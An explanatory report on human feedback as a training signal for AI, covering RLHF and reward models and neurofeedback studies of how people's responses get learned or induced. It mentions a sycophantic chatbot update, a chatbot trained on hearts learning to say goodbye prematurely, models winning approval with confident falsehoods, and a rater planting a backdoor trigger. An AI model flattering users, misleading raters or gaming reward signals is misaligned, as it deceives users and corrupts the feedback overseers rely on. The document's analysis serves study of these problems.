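# Human feedback as a learned behaviour: strategic and induced signals in AI training

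## Human feedback in AI training and how a response can be learned

In AI training, human feedback is a person's reaction to something an AI system has produced. It may be a deliberate rating (such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers), a by-product of use (such as a click), or a brain response that a machine reads as a reward. A reaction counts as a *feedback signal* if a training process uses it as evidence of how good an output is. Developers rely on these signals because much of what they want from a system, such as tact, is easier to recognise than to write down as a rule.

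A reaction is also behaviour, and people learn behaviour from its consequences. Someone who knows how a rating affects training may choose it for that effect. Someone who has used a system for months may react differently from how she did at the start. Psychologists and neuroscientists know a good deal about how consequences shape responses, partly from experiments in which people learn to change their own brain activity. Machine learning research, however, has mostly treated people's reactions as measurements.

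### How a reaction becomes a reward

Suppose a user pastes a job application letter into a chatbot and asks for comments. The chatbot answers, and she presses thumbs-up. The company stores the exchange and her rating, and later uses many such records to adjust the model so that it is more likely to give the kinds of answers people approved of. The adjusted model then answers the next users, who also rate its answers.

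For language models, the programs behind chatbots, the standard form of this loop is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a request. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how people would score an output. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use a reward model in place of people because human preferences are expensive, at about a dollar or more each by Lambert's estimate. Because the reward model is imperfect, they usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to where it started.

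To get the preferences, developers typically show a rater two answers to the same request and ask which is better. Say answer A points out that the applicant's letter never mentions the job's main requirement, while answer B calls the letter wonderful. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for contests between pairs, gives each answer a score s and turns the gap between the scores into a probability:

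P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the exponent is −1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%. In training, developers start with the raters' choices and adjust the reward model until its probabilities fit them as well as they can. If 73 raters in 100 picked A, the fitted gap will be about 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, calls the formula "a local approximation to a complex feedback process", and adds that its scores for outputs unlike any that people have compared are extrapolation.

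A thumbs-up rates a single answer rather than comparing two, so it needs a slightly different reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Meta built from the heart reactions in its chatbot. Users left a heart on roughly one message in a thousand. The team assembled a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a model to estimate the probability that an answer would get one. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the real changes in the rate of hearts. The team then trained new chatbots partly on those scores and tested them on live users. The version that gave hearts the most weight drew 28% more of them than the baseline, but it lost 16% on a separate measure of helpfulness based on the choices of paid annotators.

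### The assumption of a fixed response

A person's *response function* is the rule by which, at a given time, she turns an output into a feedback signal. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) formalize the usual model of it in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In this model, feedback depends on the person, the example she is judging and random noise, and her desires fit a single reward function. The formula has no term for outputs she saw earlier. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the framework departs from reality in several ways.

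The loop assumes that the response function stays fixed and that it reflects quality. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) think something like this holds when raters agree on what they are judging, have stable attitudes towards it, and answer through an interface that does not distort those attitudes. Choosing between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one plausibly meets these conditions. Judging whether a text is harmful or politically neutral often does not, and in such cases people may form an opinion on the spot. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. However, raters can be inconsistent without having learned anything.

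Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, let the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula depend on the rater's state at the time. The reward model then fits the average of the probabilities over all the states in the data. If a lasting change took our applicant from preferring criticism by a score gap of 1 in January to preferring praise by the same gap in June, she would pick criticism 73% of the time in January and 27% in June. With equal numbers of choices from each month, the average would be 50%, so the fitted scores would be equal even though she had a preference in both months.

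Random variation in ratings would average out as the data grew, but a persistent shift in one direction would not. If many raters shift together, adding more raters helps less than expected. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus on raters strained by distressing work, and they offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but do not measure an effect. The same algebra applies whatever has changed the rater.

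### Operant conditioning and neurofeedback

Rewards can change people's responses. In operant conditioning, a behaviour becomes more or less frequent because of what follows it. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever presses it more. Brain activity can be conditioned in the same way. *EEG-Neurofeedback as a Tool to Modulate Cognition and Behavior* (Enriquez-Geppert, Huster and Herrmann, 2017) describes early experiments in which Fetz rewarded macaque monkeys when single cells in their motor cortex fired, and the monkeys learned to make the cells fire more. Kamiya was among the first to show that people could learn to control their alpha waves, a brain rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles a second.

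*Neurofeedback* grew out of this work. It teaches people to change their own brain activity by showing them a live measure of it or rewarding them based on that measure. A session goes roughly as follows.

1. **Measure.** Electrodes on the scalp or a brain scanner record activity, and software strips out contamination from blinks and muscles.
2. **Decode.** The software extracts the feature that the experimenter wants to train, for example the strength of one rhythm.
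3. **Display.** The participant sees or hears that feature as a moving bar or a changing tone.
4. **Reward.** When the feature reaches a threshold, something pleasant or encouraging follows.
5. **Repeat.** The participant tries again, keeps what worked and drops what did not.

The display of a person's brain activity can be separate from the reward for controlling it. *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* describes training in which the display was a tone whose pitch followed the firing of cells in a patient's motor area, updated every 250 milliseconds. In some sessions, another short sound marked success and served as the reward. The reward can also be money. *Real-Time fMRI Neurofeedback Training of Selective Attention in Older Adults* reports a study in which participants collected points for regulating their brain activity over seven sessions, and the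 points converted into a bonus of up to $100.

On one account, which Enriquez-Geppert and colleagues summarise, people can learn to control activity in a particular patch of cortex without knowing how at the start. Brain activity fluctuates at random and sometimes crosses the reward threshold by chance. The brain retains the rewarded state as a target, and later attempts get better at reproducing it. Conditioning does not fully explain the learning, because people also use deliberate strategies and attention matters. But according to the review *Neurofeedback for functional neurological disorders*, rewards can shape brain activity even in people who are unaware of any strategy.

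People learn whatever earns the reward, which may not be what the experimenter intended. Enriquez-Geppert and colleagues warn that if the software fails to remove eye artefacts, participants may learn to move their eyes instead of changing their brain rhythms. Learning also adjusts when the rule for earning the reward changes. *Real-time closed-loop feedback system for mouse mesoscale cortical signal and movement control* reports that mice reached success rates above 70% by their tenth session of controlling a cortical signal. When the experimenters changed the rule on day 11, performance fell sharply, and the mice then learned the new rule.

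Participants can improve during training because they practise, settle down or expect results, so improvement alone does not show that the reward caused it. Researchers therefore give a comparison group *sham feedback*, a display that does not depend on the participant's own target activity and is often a recording of someone else's session. The trial plan *A protocol for MIndfulness-based Neurofeedback to augment DBT psychotherapy* explains that when each control participant is shown the session of a participant who received real feedback, both see the same amount of apparent success, so they should be about equally motivated, and participants cannot easily tell which group they are in.

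Neurofeedback studies need a proper control. *A Guide to Literature Informed Decisions*, a review of brain-scanner studies, cites a finding that sham neurofeedback helped people with insomnia as much as real neurofeedback did, and counts 53 published studies that lacked a proper control. Sham feedback also has a weakness when the display averages activity over long stretches, say 30 seconds. Control participants follow the same instructions, so their activity may rise at about the times when the recording shows a rise.

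### Two learners in one loop

In an actual RLHF training loop, both the person and the machine may learn. The usual description has the person applying a fixed rule while the machine learns, which is the reverse of the usual neurofeedback experiment. But while the applicant's thumbs-up rewards the chatbot, the chatbot's answers are also consequences for her that can shape her later feedback.

She may not learn much this way, because conditioning works best when the consequence comes at once. Neurofeedback displays often respond within a fraction of a second, whereas a heart in Meta's system went into a dataset of a million examples and could affect only a later model. The model's training therefore gives a single user pressing a button in a public chatbot almost nothing to learn from.

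Some ways of learning how to give feedback are quicker. Praise in an answer immediately rewards a user for asking and for staying. A system with memory across conversations can adapt to her within days. Clients give paid raters feedback on their ratings. People can also reason about consequences they have never experienced. For example, a user who has read that thumbs-up data is used to train the model can act on that knowledge the first time she sees the button.

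Evidence that users of a deployed chatbot did change is harder to find. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal, and that users in the trial seemed to like the result while some expert testers felt something was slightly off. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had given too much weight to immediate reactions and too little thought to how people's interactions with the chatbot change over time. This admission does not show that anyone's standards had changed. Meta's live test does not show this either, because it compared the rate of hearts between chatbots and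 did not check whether the people pressing the button had changed. For paid raters, Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labelling on a person's preferences as an open question.

### Four explanations of one thumbs-up

Go back to the applicant and her thumbs-up. The company's database will contain the same entry in all of the following cases.

She may have read that her letter omits the main requirement, seen that this is true, and pressed the button because she thought the answer was good. This is a *genuine evaluation* because the signal depends on her own judgement of the output's quality. She is reporting what she thinks, even if she is mistaken.

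Or she thought the answer was mediocre but pressed thumbs-up because it was the first one without bullet points and she hoped to get more like it. That is a *strategic response*, a signal chosen for its effect on the learner or the result. She would not bother if she believed that nobody recorded the press. Her motive is harmless, but strategic responses can also be malicious. Casper and colleagues describe how a rater could approve of bad behaviour whenever a certain phrase appears, to plant a hidden trigger in the model.

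In another version of the story, the chatbot has called her letters wonderful for months. This praise would have meant little to her on the first day, but now she expects it, finds criticism cold, and presses thumbs-up when she is praised. She has no plan and is not pretending. Her thumbs-up is an *induced response*, because earlier outputs or rewards have changed the response function that produces it.

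Finally, the chatbot may have told her, confidently but falsely, that recruiters' software discards any letter of more than 250 words. She cannot check this, and the answer sounds expert, so she approves. This is an *exploited error*. The output scores highly because of a fixed flaw in her judgement, and it does not change her, since she would have approved the same answer on the first day. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that raters may reward confidence in a wrong answer, and a model trained on approval can learn to win it by misleading people.

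Something similar but milder happened with Meta's chatbot, whose training exploited a fixed user habit that was more a courtesy than a mistake about quality. Users tended to leave a heart when a conversation was ending, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In the version trained with the most weight on hearts, the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye to people who had not finished.

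The categories overlap. The applicant's response may be both induced and strategic if she has grown fond of praise and presses the button to get more of it. In the case of the false word limit, her approval is sincere but based on faulty judgement.

The most important overlap is between induced responses and genuine evaluations, because a learned response can still be genuine. Suppose the applicant sends off three letters that the chatbot praised and hears nothing. She rewrites the fourth to address its criticisms and gets an interview. From then on she gives a thumbs-up to criticism. Her response is induced, because earlier outputs and their results changed her response function, but it is also her own judgement, and a better one than she could have made on the first day.

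Companies that buy ratings count on this kind of learning. Lambert describes a typical contract of about six weeks, in which the first weeks are for calibration and the buyer expects to discard more of the early data than the later data. It is less clear whether calibration improves raters' judgement or teaches them the client's taste. Lambert also leaves open whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values.

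Stability also doesn't show which kind of learning has taken place. Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs of a genuine preference: consistency over time, consistency across different wordings, a fit with related attitudes, and the power to predict what people actually choose. The applicant who learned from her rejections would not be consistent over time, at least while she was learning, whereas a user with a settled taste for flattery would be. A changed response should instead be judged by whether it now follows quality more closely than before, which requires some evidence of quality other than the response itself.

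## People who learn to raise a brain signal on purpose

People can deliberately change some brain signals, although these might seem harder to fake than a thumbs-up rating. Several research teams have asked volunteers to raise activity in reward-related brain regions at will. Many volunteers can do it, mostly by thinking about something pleasant, but the gains from training often disappear when they can no longer see a display of their brain activity.

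### Raising activity in the midbrain

The main experiments target the midbrain, a small region deep in the brain whose dopamine-releasing cells fire at unexpected signs of reward. It includes the ventral tegmental area (VTA), which is more involved in reward, and the substantia nigra, which is more involved in movement. Scalp electrodes locate activity only roughly, so the experimenters use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a scan that tracks oxygen in the blood as an indirect measure of nerve cell activity. Participants see the effect of a thought only after a delay, because the blood response starts about one second after the nerve cells become active and peaks at about six seconds (Sitaram, Sanchez-Corzo and colleagues, 2024, *Mechanisms of brain self-regulation*).

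Sulzer, Sitaram and colleagues (2013), in *Neurofeedback-mediated self-regulation of the dopaminergic midbrain*, asked 32 people to imagine rewarding scenes in the scanner. Fifteen of them saw a display that rose with their midbrain activity, and the other 17 saw one that fell when their activity rose. *Analysis of individual differences in neurofeedback training illuminates successful self-regulation* (Hellrung, Kirschner and colleagues, 2022), a reanalysis of the data, describes the procedure. Participants imagined something rewarding at the cue "Happy Time!" and did something neutral, such as mental arithmetic, at the cue "Rest". The experimenters suggested imagining good food, an achievement, time with friends or family, a hobby or romance. A smiley face moved up and down with the signal. According to *Voluntary Control of Brain Reward Circuitry*, a summary from the US National Institute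 on Drug Abuse, romantic or sexual imagery worked best.

Both groups could raise their midbrain activity by imagery before they had seen any feedback. Training with the true display improved this ability, but training with the inverted display did not. Some of this difference may have arisen because the inverted display discouraged effective imagery. When someone in that group found a good image, the smiley sank, which gave them a reason to abandon the image. Sham feedback would not have the same systematic effect.

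Jeff MacInnes, Kathryn Dickerson and their colleagues at Duke University used a wider set of controls. *Self-Motivation Can Help Tune Your Brain* (Duke Today, 2016) describes how they asked people to make themselves feel motivated for 20 seconds at a time, using any strategy they liked. Without feedback, participants could not raise their VTA activity consistently. Some of them then saw a thermometer that tracked it. One participant explains in Scientific American's *Training the Brain's Motivation Center* that the other groups saw feedback from a different brain region, fake feedback or a visual distraction, and that everyone then tried once more with no feedback. Only the people who had seen their true VTA signal could now raise it reliably. Some of them had imagined a parent or coach cheering them on, and others had imagined scenes in which their efforts paid off.

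Untrained participants raised the signal with imagery alone in Sulzer's experiment but not in MacInnes's. The instructions may partly explain the difference, since imagining a favourite meal is a more definite task than feeling motivated. MacInnes's team also targeted only the VTA, while Sulzer's targeted the VTA and substantia nigra together.

### Who learns, and whether control lasts

Many people never learn to control the signal. Vargas, Araya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-regulation learning as active inference*, report that only about half of people succeed at neurofeedback. In the data they analysed, from training on a movement-related area, 9 of 18 people learned. But the failure rate depends heavily on how long the experimenter continues the training. Scharnowski, Veit and colleagues (2015), in *Manipulating motor performance and memory through real-time fMRI neurofeedback*, trained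 seven volunteers until they reached a fixed statistical criterion. All seven reached it, after 12 to 22 eight-minute runs spread over four to six days. Participants in the midbrain experiments that Hellrung and colleagues analysed had only two or three runs.

A stricter test is to take the display away. Hellrung and colleagues pooled Sulzer's data with those of 28 healthy people from a later experiment, and calculated for each person how much control the training had added:

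transfer = (imagery − rest, after training) − (imagery − rest, before training)

All four measurements come from runs without feedback. If someone's midbrain signal was 0.3 units higher during imagery than during rest before training, and 0.5 units higher afterwards, the transfer is 0.2. The average transfer was 0.01 and −0.02 in the two groups with true feedback and −0.05 in the group with inverted feedback, and the differences were not significant. On average, then, training did not make participants better at raising the signal without the display. They may still have been able to raise it by imagery, since a transfer of zero only means that they were no better at it than before.

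Results varied widely from person to person. Among the 42 people with true feedback, those who improved most during training also tended to show the most transfer (a rank correlation of 0.62). The inverted group showed no reliable relation. Noise in the scans alone would not easily explain why gains during training went with gains afterwards in only one group. Some people probably did learn, and others did worse at the end than at the start, perhaps because they were tired or bored.

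Both teams measured control soon after training, so "lasting" here means little more than that control continued without the display. Scharnowski and colleagues tested their volunteers again a few days later, still without feedback. People can retain control of other signals for much longer. Strehl (2014), in *What learning theories can teach us in designing neurofeedback treatments*, cites follow-up studies in which children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder could still control slow voltage shifts at the scalp two years after treatment, and patients with epilepsy could after nine years. Learning to control the midbrain may take more training. *Co-Boost*, the plan for a trial that combines neurofeedback with ketamine, notes that cocaine users in an earlier study showed no transfer after a single session, and calls for repeated sessions.

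### How people acquire control

The simplest explanation is that people use explicit strategies. They try out thoughts, watch the display and keep the thoughts that work. This fits the midbrain experiments well, because participants could usually describe what they had done and because, in Sulzer's experiment, imagery worked before there was any feedback to learn from. It also helps explain why, in a result cited by Sitaram and colleagues, people who used imagery did better with feedback delayed by about 20 seconds than with continuous feedback. Presumably the delay let them concentrate on an image first and judge it afterwards. However, conscious strategy can't be the whole explanation, because Strehl describes a study of a movement-related brain rhythm in which the people who reported no particular strategy improved the most.

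Operant conditioning does not need one. Sitaram and colleagues mention monkeys that learned to change their neural activity when the only feedback was electrical stimulation of their reward centres. In people, the theory predicts that surprise fades with learning. Suppose a participant expects the smiley to rise by two steps, thinks of a beach, and sees it rise by five. The result is three steps better than she expected, so she becomes more likely to think of the beach again. Once she expects five steps and gets five, she is no longer surprised and has no reason to change. Someone who cannot find a link between thoughts and feedback should go on being surprised.

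Hellrung and colleagues looked for this pattern. They used the moment-to-moment change in the midbrain signal as a rough measure of surprise and compared it with activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in deliberate control. During training, the relation between the two weakened more in people who later showed more transfer, as the theory predicts. But the measure is indirect, and people would also use this brain area to choose an image and hold it in mind. The finding fits a *dual-process* theory, proposed by some researchers, in which people deliberately produce candidate thoughts and reward selects the good ones.

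*Success and failure of controlling the real‐time functional magnetic resonance imaging neurofeedback* (Skottnik, Sorger and colleagues, 2019) offers further evidence that the display works as a reward. Ten people each chose a mental task, such as inner speech or imagining music, and tried to bring a related brain area to 30%, 60% or 90% of its maximum, in one session with feedback and another without it. The striatum, a region central to learning from reward, was more active with feedback, and its activity reflected, with a delay of a few seconds, how close the person had come to the target.

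Conditioning in this sense can be goal-directed. Strehl reports an experiment in which rodents earned food or sugar water by changing the activity of cells in their motor cortex. Animals that had just eaten or drunk their fill produced the rewarded activity less often. They seem to have controlled the signal to get the reward, and to have tried less when they no longer wanted it.

Strehl prefers to think of the ability as a skill, like swimming. Learners first search for what works, with close attention, then practise and drop their mistakes, and eventually perform without thinking. This helps to explain why some patients retain control for years and why a good performer may be unable to name a strategy. It also fits experiments, reviewed by Sitaram and colleagues, in which monkeys moved a cursor with their neural activity. When the experimenters changed the link between cells and cursor,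 the monkeys adapted quickly if they could reuse existing patterns of activity, but typically needed several days if they had to develop new ones. A volunteer who imagines a loved one in the scanner may likewise need little training, because she is using a pattern she already has.

According to *active inference*, a more general theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and acts to make the predictions come true. A participant who expects the thermometer to rise would change their brain activity until they see it rise. Vargas and colleagues tested this on data from the 18 people mentioned above, all men. Some had received only feedback, and others had also received money, advice to imagine movements, or both. The team compared models of how the brain regions influenced each other. In successful learners, higher regions had a stronger influence on the target area, which Vargas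 and colleagues interpret as support for active inference over reinforcement learning.

This is weak evidence for active inference in particular, because people who deliberately try one mental image after another would also show a strong influence from higher regions, and each group had only nine people. For reward regions, explicit imagery explains the most with the fewest assumptions, since Sulzer's participants could raise the signal before feedback had reinforced anything. Conditioning and practice are more useful for explaining who improves from there.

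### Signals that move by an unintended route

All of these theories assume that participants change the brain activity that the experimenter means to train, but an fMRI scanner measures that activity only indirectly, through blood. When people hold their breath, carbon dioxide builds up, blood vessels in the brain widen and the scan signal changes across large areas. A participant who breathes differently whenever she tries to raise the thermometer, even unknowingly, could therefore succeed without any change in the target cells. Strehl warns of the same problem with breathing and muscle tension, and Enriquez-Geppert and colleagues warn of it with eye movements. Training alpha waves has a similar weakness, because they grow stronger when people close their eyes.

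Scharnowski and colleagues designed their experiment to block such routes. They displayed the difference between two regions with different jobs, one involved in controlling movement and the other in remembering scenes and words. If a deep breath adds the same amount c to both signals, it drops out:

(movement + c) − (memory + c) = movement − memory

Participants also had to raise the difference in some periods and lower it in others. Scharnowski and colleagues argue that control in both directions rules out general effort or arousal as the explanation, because these could move the signal in only one direction.

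The argument is good but has limits. Subtraction fully removes the effect of breathing only if breathing affects both regions equally. If it adds 3 units to one and 2 to the other, the participant can still exploit the remaining 1 unit. Requiring control in both directions does not fully solve this problem, because a person could tense up to raise the line and relax to lower it. The two safeguards together are still much stronger than either alone.

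In the midbrain experiments, bodily changes are harder to separate from changes in the brain. Sulzer and colleagues measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating and so indicates emotional arousal. They found that it was related to people's control of the midbrain, though the relationship differed between the two feedback groups. If romantic imagery works best, it probably also raises the heart rate. The bodily change may help produce the higher reading, or it may only accompany the imagery.

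Some neurofeedback systems adjust the reward threshold automatically so that trainees succeed on at least 60% or 70% of attempts, which keeps them motivated. Strehl objects that a patient can then earn rewards for performing worse than the day before, or for doing nothing.

### Benefits without the intended feedback

People may also benefit from neurofeedback for reasons unrelated to the signal, and one trial shows how hard this is to tell. Nature Asia's *Brain training may help boost the immune system* (2026) reports that Nitzan Lubianiker and colleagues enrolled 85 healthy people in a study of reward activity and vaccination. According to The Mental Elf, a mental health research review site, 34 people trained on the brain's reward network, 34 received control neurofeedback and 17 received none. Those in training chose their own strategies, such as recalling a trip, and adjusted them over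 several sessions. Everyone then received a hepatitis B vaccine, and the researchers measured antibodies in their blood over the following weeks.

People who kept their VTA activity high produced more antibodies, and they tended to use thoughts involving positive expectations. But antibody levels did not differ significantly between the groups. The group comparison is the better test of whether training had an effect, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random but did not assign them a level of VTA activity. People who can keep a hopeful thought in mind in a scanner may differ from others in mood, sleep or health, and any of these might affect their response to a vaccine. The trial therefore links reward activity with antibodies but does not show that training the reward network raised them.

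*A Guide to Literature Informed Decisions* reports that sham neurofeedback worked as well as real neurofeedback for insomnia. Encouragement may be part of the reason. Strehl discusses children who saw false feedback but were praised when their attempts had really succeeded, and concludes that the praise mattered more than the display. A patient who rates such a treatment highly may really feel better but be wrong about what helped.

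### Reward activity without a judgement

Suppose the chatbot company from the earlier example used readings from the job applicant's midbrain in place of her thumbs-up. She reads a mediocre answer about her letter. If she knows how the system works and wants more answers in this style, she can think about someone she loves, and the answer gets a high score. This response is strategic, even though the signal looks involuntary. The reading might also go up without any plan on her part, because her mind wanders to the salary or she is pleased to have finished a difficult paragraph. In each case, the signal carries no information about whether the answer was good.

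Skottnik's experiment provides some evidence for the last possibility. None of the ten participants used emotions to control the signal, yet their striatum responded to how well they were doing. If the applicant is trying to complete a task with the chatbot's help, some of her reward activity could likewise reflect her own progress, and a bad answer that arrives while she is doing well would be partly rewarded.

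Scharnowski and colleagues trained people to control activity in a memory region that is normally active when people store scenes and words. They expected participants to remember more words when they raised this activity on purpose, but deliberate control of the region interfered with memory. Perhaps participants were busy picturing buildings and landscapes, which some of them had used to control the signal, and had less capacity left for the words. Midbrain activity could likewise stop reflecting what people value once they have a reason to produce it, so it would not be enough to show that the two normally go together.

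The volunteers raised a signal on request, which does not mean that they came to value anything differently. R. Alison Adcock, who led the Duke study, told Duke Today that her team had not tested whether the training changed behaviour.

### From volunteers to ordinary raters

The neurofeedback failure rate of about one half does not apply to buttons and written ratings, because raters already know how to press a button, while neurofeedback participants had to discover how to change a hidden signal.

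The experiments are more informative about systems that would use brain activity as feedback. Sulzer's result before training is the most likely to carry over to such systems, because it required no display or practice. A rater who knew that a system rewarded midbrain activity might be able to raise it the same day. The Duke result casts doubt on this, because people who tried to motivate themselves without a display did not consistently raise their midbrain activity. A rater who didn't know what the system measured would have no reason to try, although people can learn to change a brain signal without being aware of it.

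The samples are also narrow. Of the 59 people in the analysis by Hellrung and colleagues, 45 were men, and both experiments recruited healthy adults between 24 and 35. All of them lay in a scanner and only had to follow the cues. Someone who rates answers for a living has far more hours in which to pick up habits, but usually gets no feedback like the smiley face to show which habits work.

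## Neurofeedback that changed what people liked without their knowing

The volunteers in the midbrain experiments knew what they were trying to do. With *decoded neurofeedback*, experimenters can hide the aim and then test whether people's judgements change. They reward a pattern of brain activity that a statistical model, the decoder, has linked to a mental state such as liking a face. Participants try to earn the reward without knowing which mental state it stands for. In one such experiment, people came to like some faces more or less, depending on which pattern had earned them money.

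### A decoder for liking

In *Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region* (2016), Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues first asked each participant to rate how much they liked 400 photographs of faces, from 1 to 10. Each face appeared for half a second, and the participant then had six seconds to decide on a rating. From the faces that each participant had rated as neutral, the team randomly picked 15 *induction faces* to use in training and 15 *baseline faces* to leave out of it.

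On another day she lay in an fMRI scanner and rated 240 of the faces again: the 100 she had liked most, the 100 she had liked least and 40 neutral ones. The team used these ratings to build a personal decoder for her cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of each half of the brain. In a pilot with three other people, activity there had predicted ratings better than activity in six other regions.

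The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels. The decoder turned the activity of about 220 of them into an estimated rating:

estimated rating = (w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + …) + b

Here each a is the activity of one voxel, each w is that voxel's weight in the decoder, and b is the participant's average rating. If the average rating is 5.5 and the weighted sum is 1.2, the estimated rating is 6.7. The estimate depends on which voxels are active, so it can rise or fall while the region's overall activity stays the same.

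### Three days of rewards

Each training trial lasted 20 seconds. The participant saw an induction face for half a second and then had six seconds to change her brain activity in any way she could. After a pause, a green disk appeared. The experimenters told her only to make the disk as large as possible, and paid her a daily bonus of up to 3,000 yen based on its average size. She did this about 160 times a day for three days, so she saw each induction face roughly 30 times.

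The size of the disk was proportional to the estimated rating for the 12 participants in the higher-preference group, and to 11 minus the estimated rating for the 12 in the lower-preference group. A brain pattern with an estimated rating of 6.7 would therefore produce a disk of size 6.7 in the first group and 4.3 in the second. Both groups received identical instructions, and neither knew that the disk had anything to do with liking. Six controls saw the same faces outside the scanner. They counted brief changes in the brightness of a dot, and the disks they saw varied at random.

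Twenty minutes after the last training session, the participants rated the faces again. Ratings of the induction faces had risen in the higher-preference group and fallen in the lower-preference group. The published test statistics imply an average change of about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the individual changes in the first group and about 1.0 times in the second, both large effects for a psychology experiment. The controls' ratings did not change significantly, and neither did any group's ratings of the baseline faces.

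People whose brain activity had shifted further during training also changed their ratings more, with a correlation of 0.78 across the 24 trained participants. Part of that correlation arose because the experiment had pushed the two groups apart, but it was still 0.57 after Shibata and colleagues removed the difference between the groups. A shift of one point in the decoded rating went with a change of about one point in the rating the person gave.

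In interviews afterwards, no participant showed any understanding of what the disk had measured. The experimenters then explained the procedure and asked participants to guess which group they had been in. Their guesses were no better than chance.

### Why the opposite directions matter

People often come to like things more just from seeing them repeatedly. They may also come to like a face that regularly appears shortly before a monetary reward. Either effect could raise ratings without any contribution from the cingulate pattern.

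Training in both directions separates these possibilities. Suppose that exposure adds 0.2 points to the rating of a face, payment adds 0.3, and the rewarded pattern moves the rating by 0.8 in its own direction:

higher-preference group: 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.8 = +1.3
lower-preference group: 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.3

Without the pattern, both groups' ratings would rise by 0.5. Exposure and payment can therefore change the size of the two results, but they cannot make one group like the faces more and the other less. Unequal payment could explain a difference, but the groups earned similar bonuses, and people who earned more did not change their ratings significantly more. A wish to please the experimenters could explain the result only if participants knew which way their ratings were supposed to go.

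The experiment does not show how the change came about. A participant in the higher-preference group may have recalled a holiday after seeing a face, received a large disk and kept recalling pleasant things. The faces would have become linked with pleasant thoughts by ordinary association. Shibata and colleagues argue against a general change in emotion because the decoded shift appeared during the six seconds of effort and not during the pauses, but a brief thought could have the same timing.

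On either account, the change in ratings was an induced response. Participants earned nothing for rating a face high or low. The experimenters rewarded a hidden measure of brain activity, and the ratings changed as a result.

The control group is the weakest part of the experiment. It had only six people, who did a different task outside the scanner, so only a large effect of exposure would have been detectable. The comparison between the two trained groups is stronger and does not depend on the controls.

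### More confidence, no more accuracy

Liking a face has no right answer, so the face experiment cannot show whether the training made anyone's judgement worse. Cortese, Amano and colleagues (2016), in *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance*, used a task with right answers. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots, said whether it was drifting left or right, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Ten people then trained for two days on brain patterns linked to high confidence and two days on patterns linked to low confidence, with a week in between. The order varied, and a disk again showed how much money they had earned.

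Confidence moved in the rewarded direction in 16 of 20 cases. Chance alone would produce a result at least this strong 0.6% of the time if the cases were independent, but they are not fully independent because ten people contributed two each. Accuracy did not change. In the team's fitted model, high-confidence training had a first-week effect of 0.37 points, or about 20%, and low-confidence training had about a third of that effect.

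The evidence for the decrease is weak. Training had much less effect in the second week than in the first, apparently because the earlier learning interfered with it. The team therefore scaled up the second-week changes before testing the averages, and even then the decrease only just reached significance on a one-sided test.

The rise in confidence is better supported, but it was clear only when participants had answered wrongly. Unlike the job applicant who learned from her rejections, participants came out of high-confidence training with confidence that was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

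Cortese, Amano and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the same data in their second paper, *Decoded fMRI neurofeedback can induce bidirectional confidence changes within single participants*, so it is not a replication. They report that participants kept most of the change in confidence over the week between the two trainings. They also acknowledge that the experimenter knew which training each participant was receiving. The team had excluded people whose confidence the decoder could not read well enough, so the results may not hold for everyone.

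### Rewards with a hidden cause

Participants in the face and confidence experiments at least knew that they had to change their brain activity, but participants in *covert neurofeedback* do not. In *Covert neurofeedback without awareness shapes cortical network spontaneous connectivity*, Ramot, Grossman and colleagues (2016) told 16 people that the study was about how the brain responds to rewards. Participants heard a pleasant sound when they won money and an unpleasant one when they lost it, and pressed a button after each. Unknown to them, the sounds depended on whether a visual region that responds mainly to faces was more active than one that responds mainly to places.

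Over five days, ten of the 16 participants heard more pleasant sounds than unpleasant ones. Sixteen coin tosses would give at least ten heads about 23% of the time, so this count is not evidence of learning, and Ramot and colleagues say that it is not significant in itself. They rely instead on activity at rest, which moved in the rewarded direction between the start and end of a day's session in the ten successful participants but not in the other six.

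This comparison doesn't rule out chance drift. If someone's activity happened to drift in the rewarded direction during each session, the team would count her as successful and would also see the change at rest. On the fourth day, the experimenters swapped the winning and losing regions for six people, including four of the successful ten. Those four people's activity still shifted towards the region that now earned money, which a constant drift would not produce. This only partly answers the objection, because four people are very few.

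The evidence that participants did not know is better. Eleven thought the sounds were random, four suspected their mood or how fast they pressed the button, and only one suspected neurofeedback. However, the team measured brain activity and did not ask whether anyone's likes or judgements had changed.

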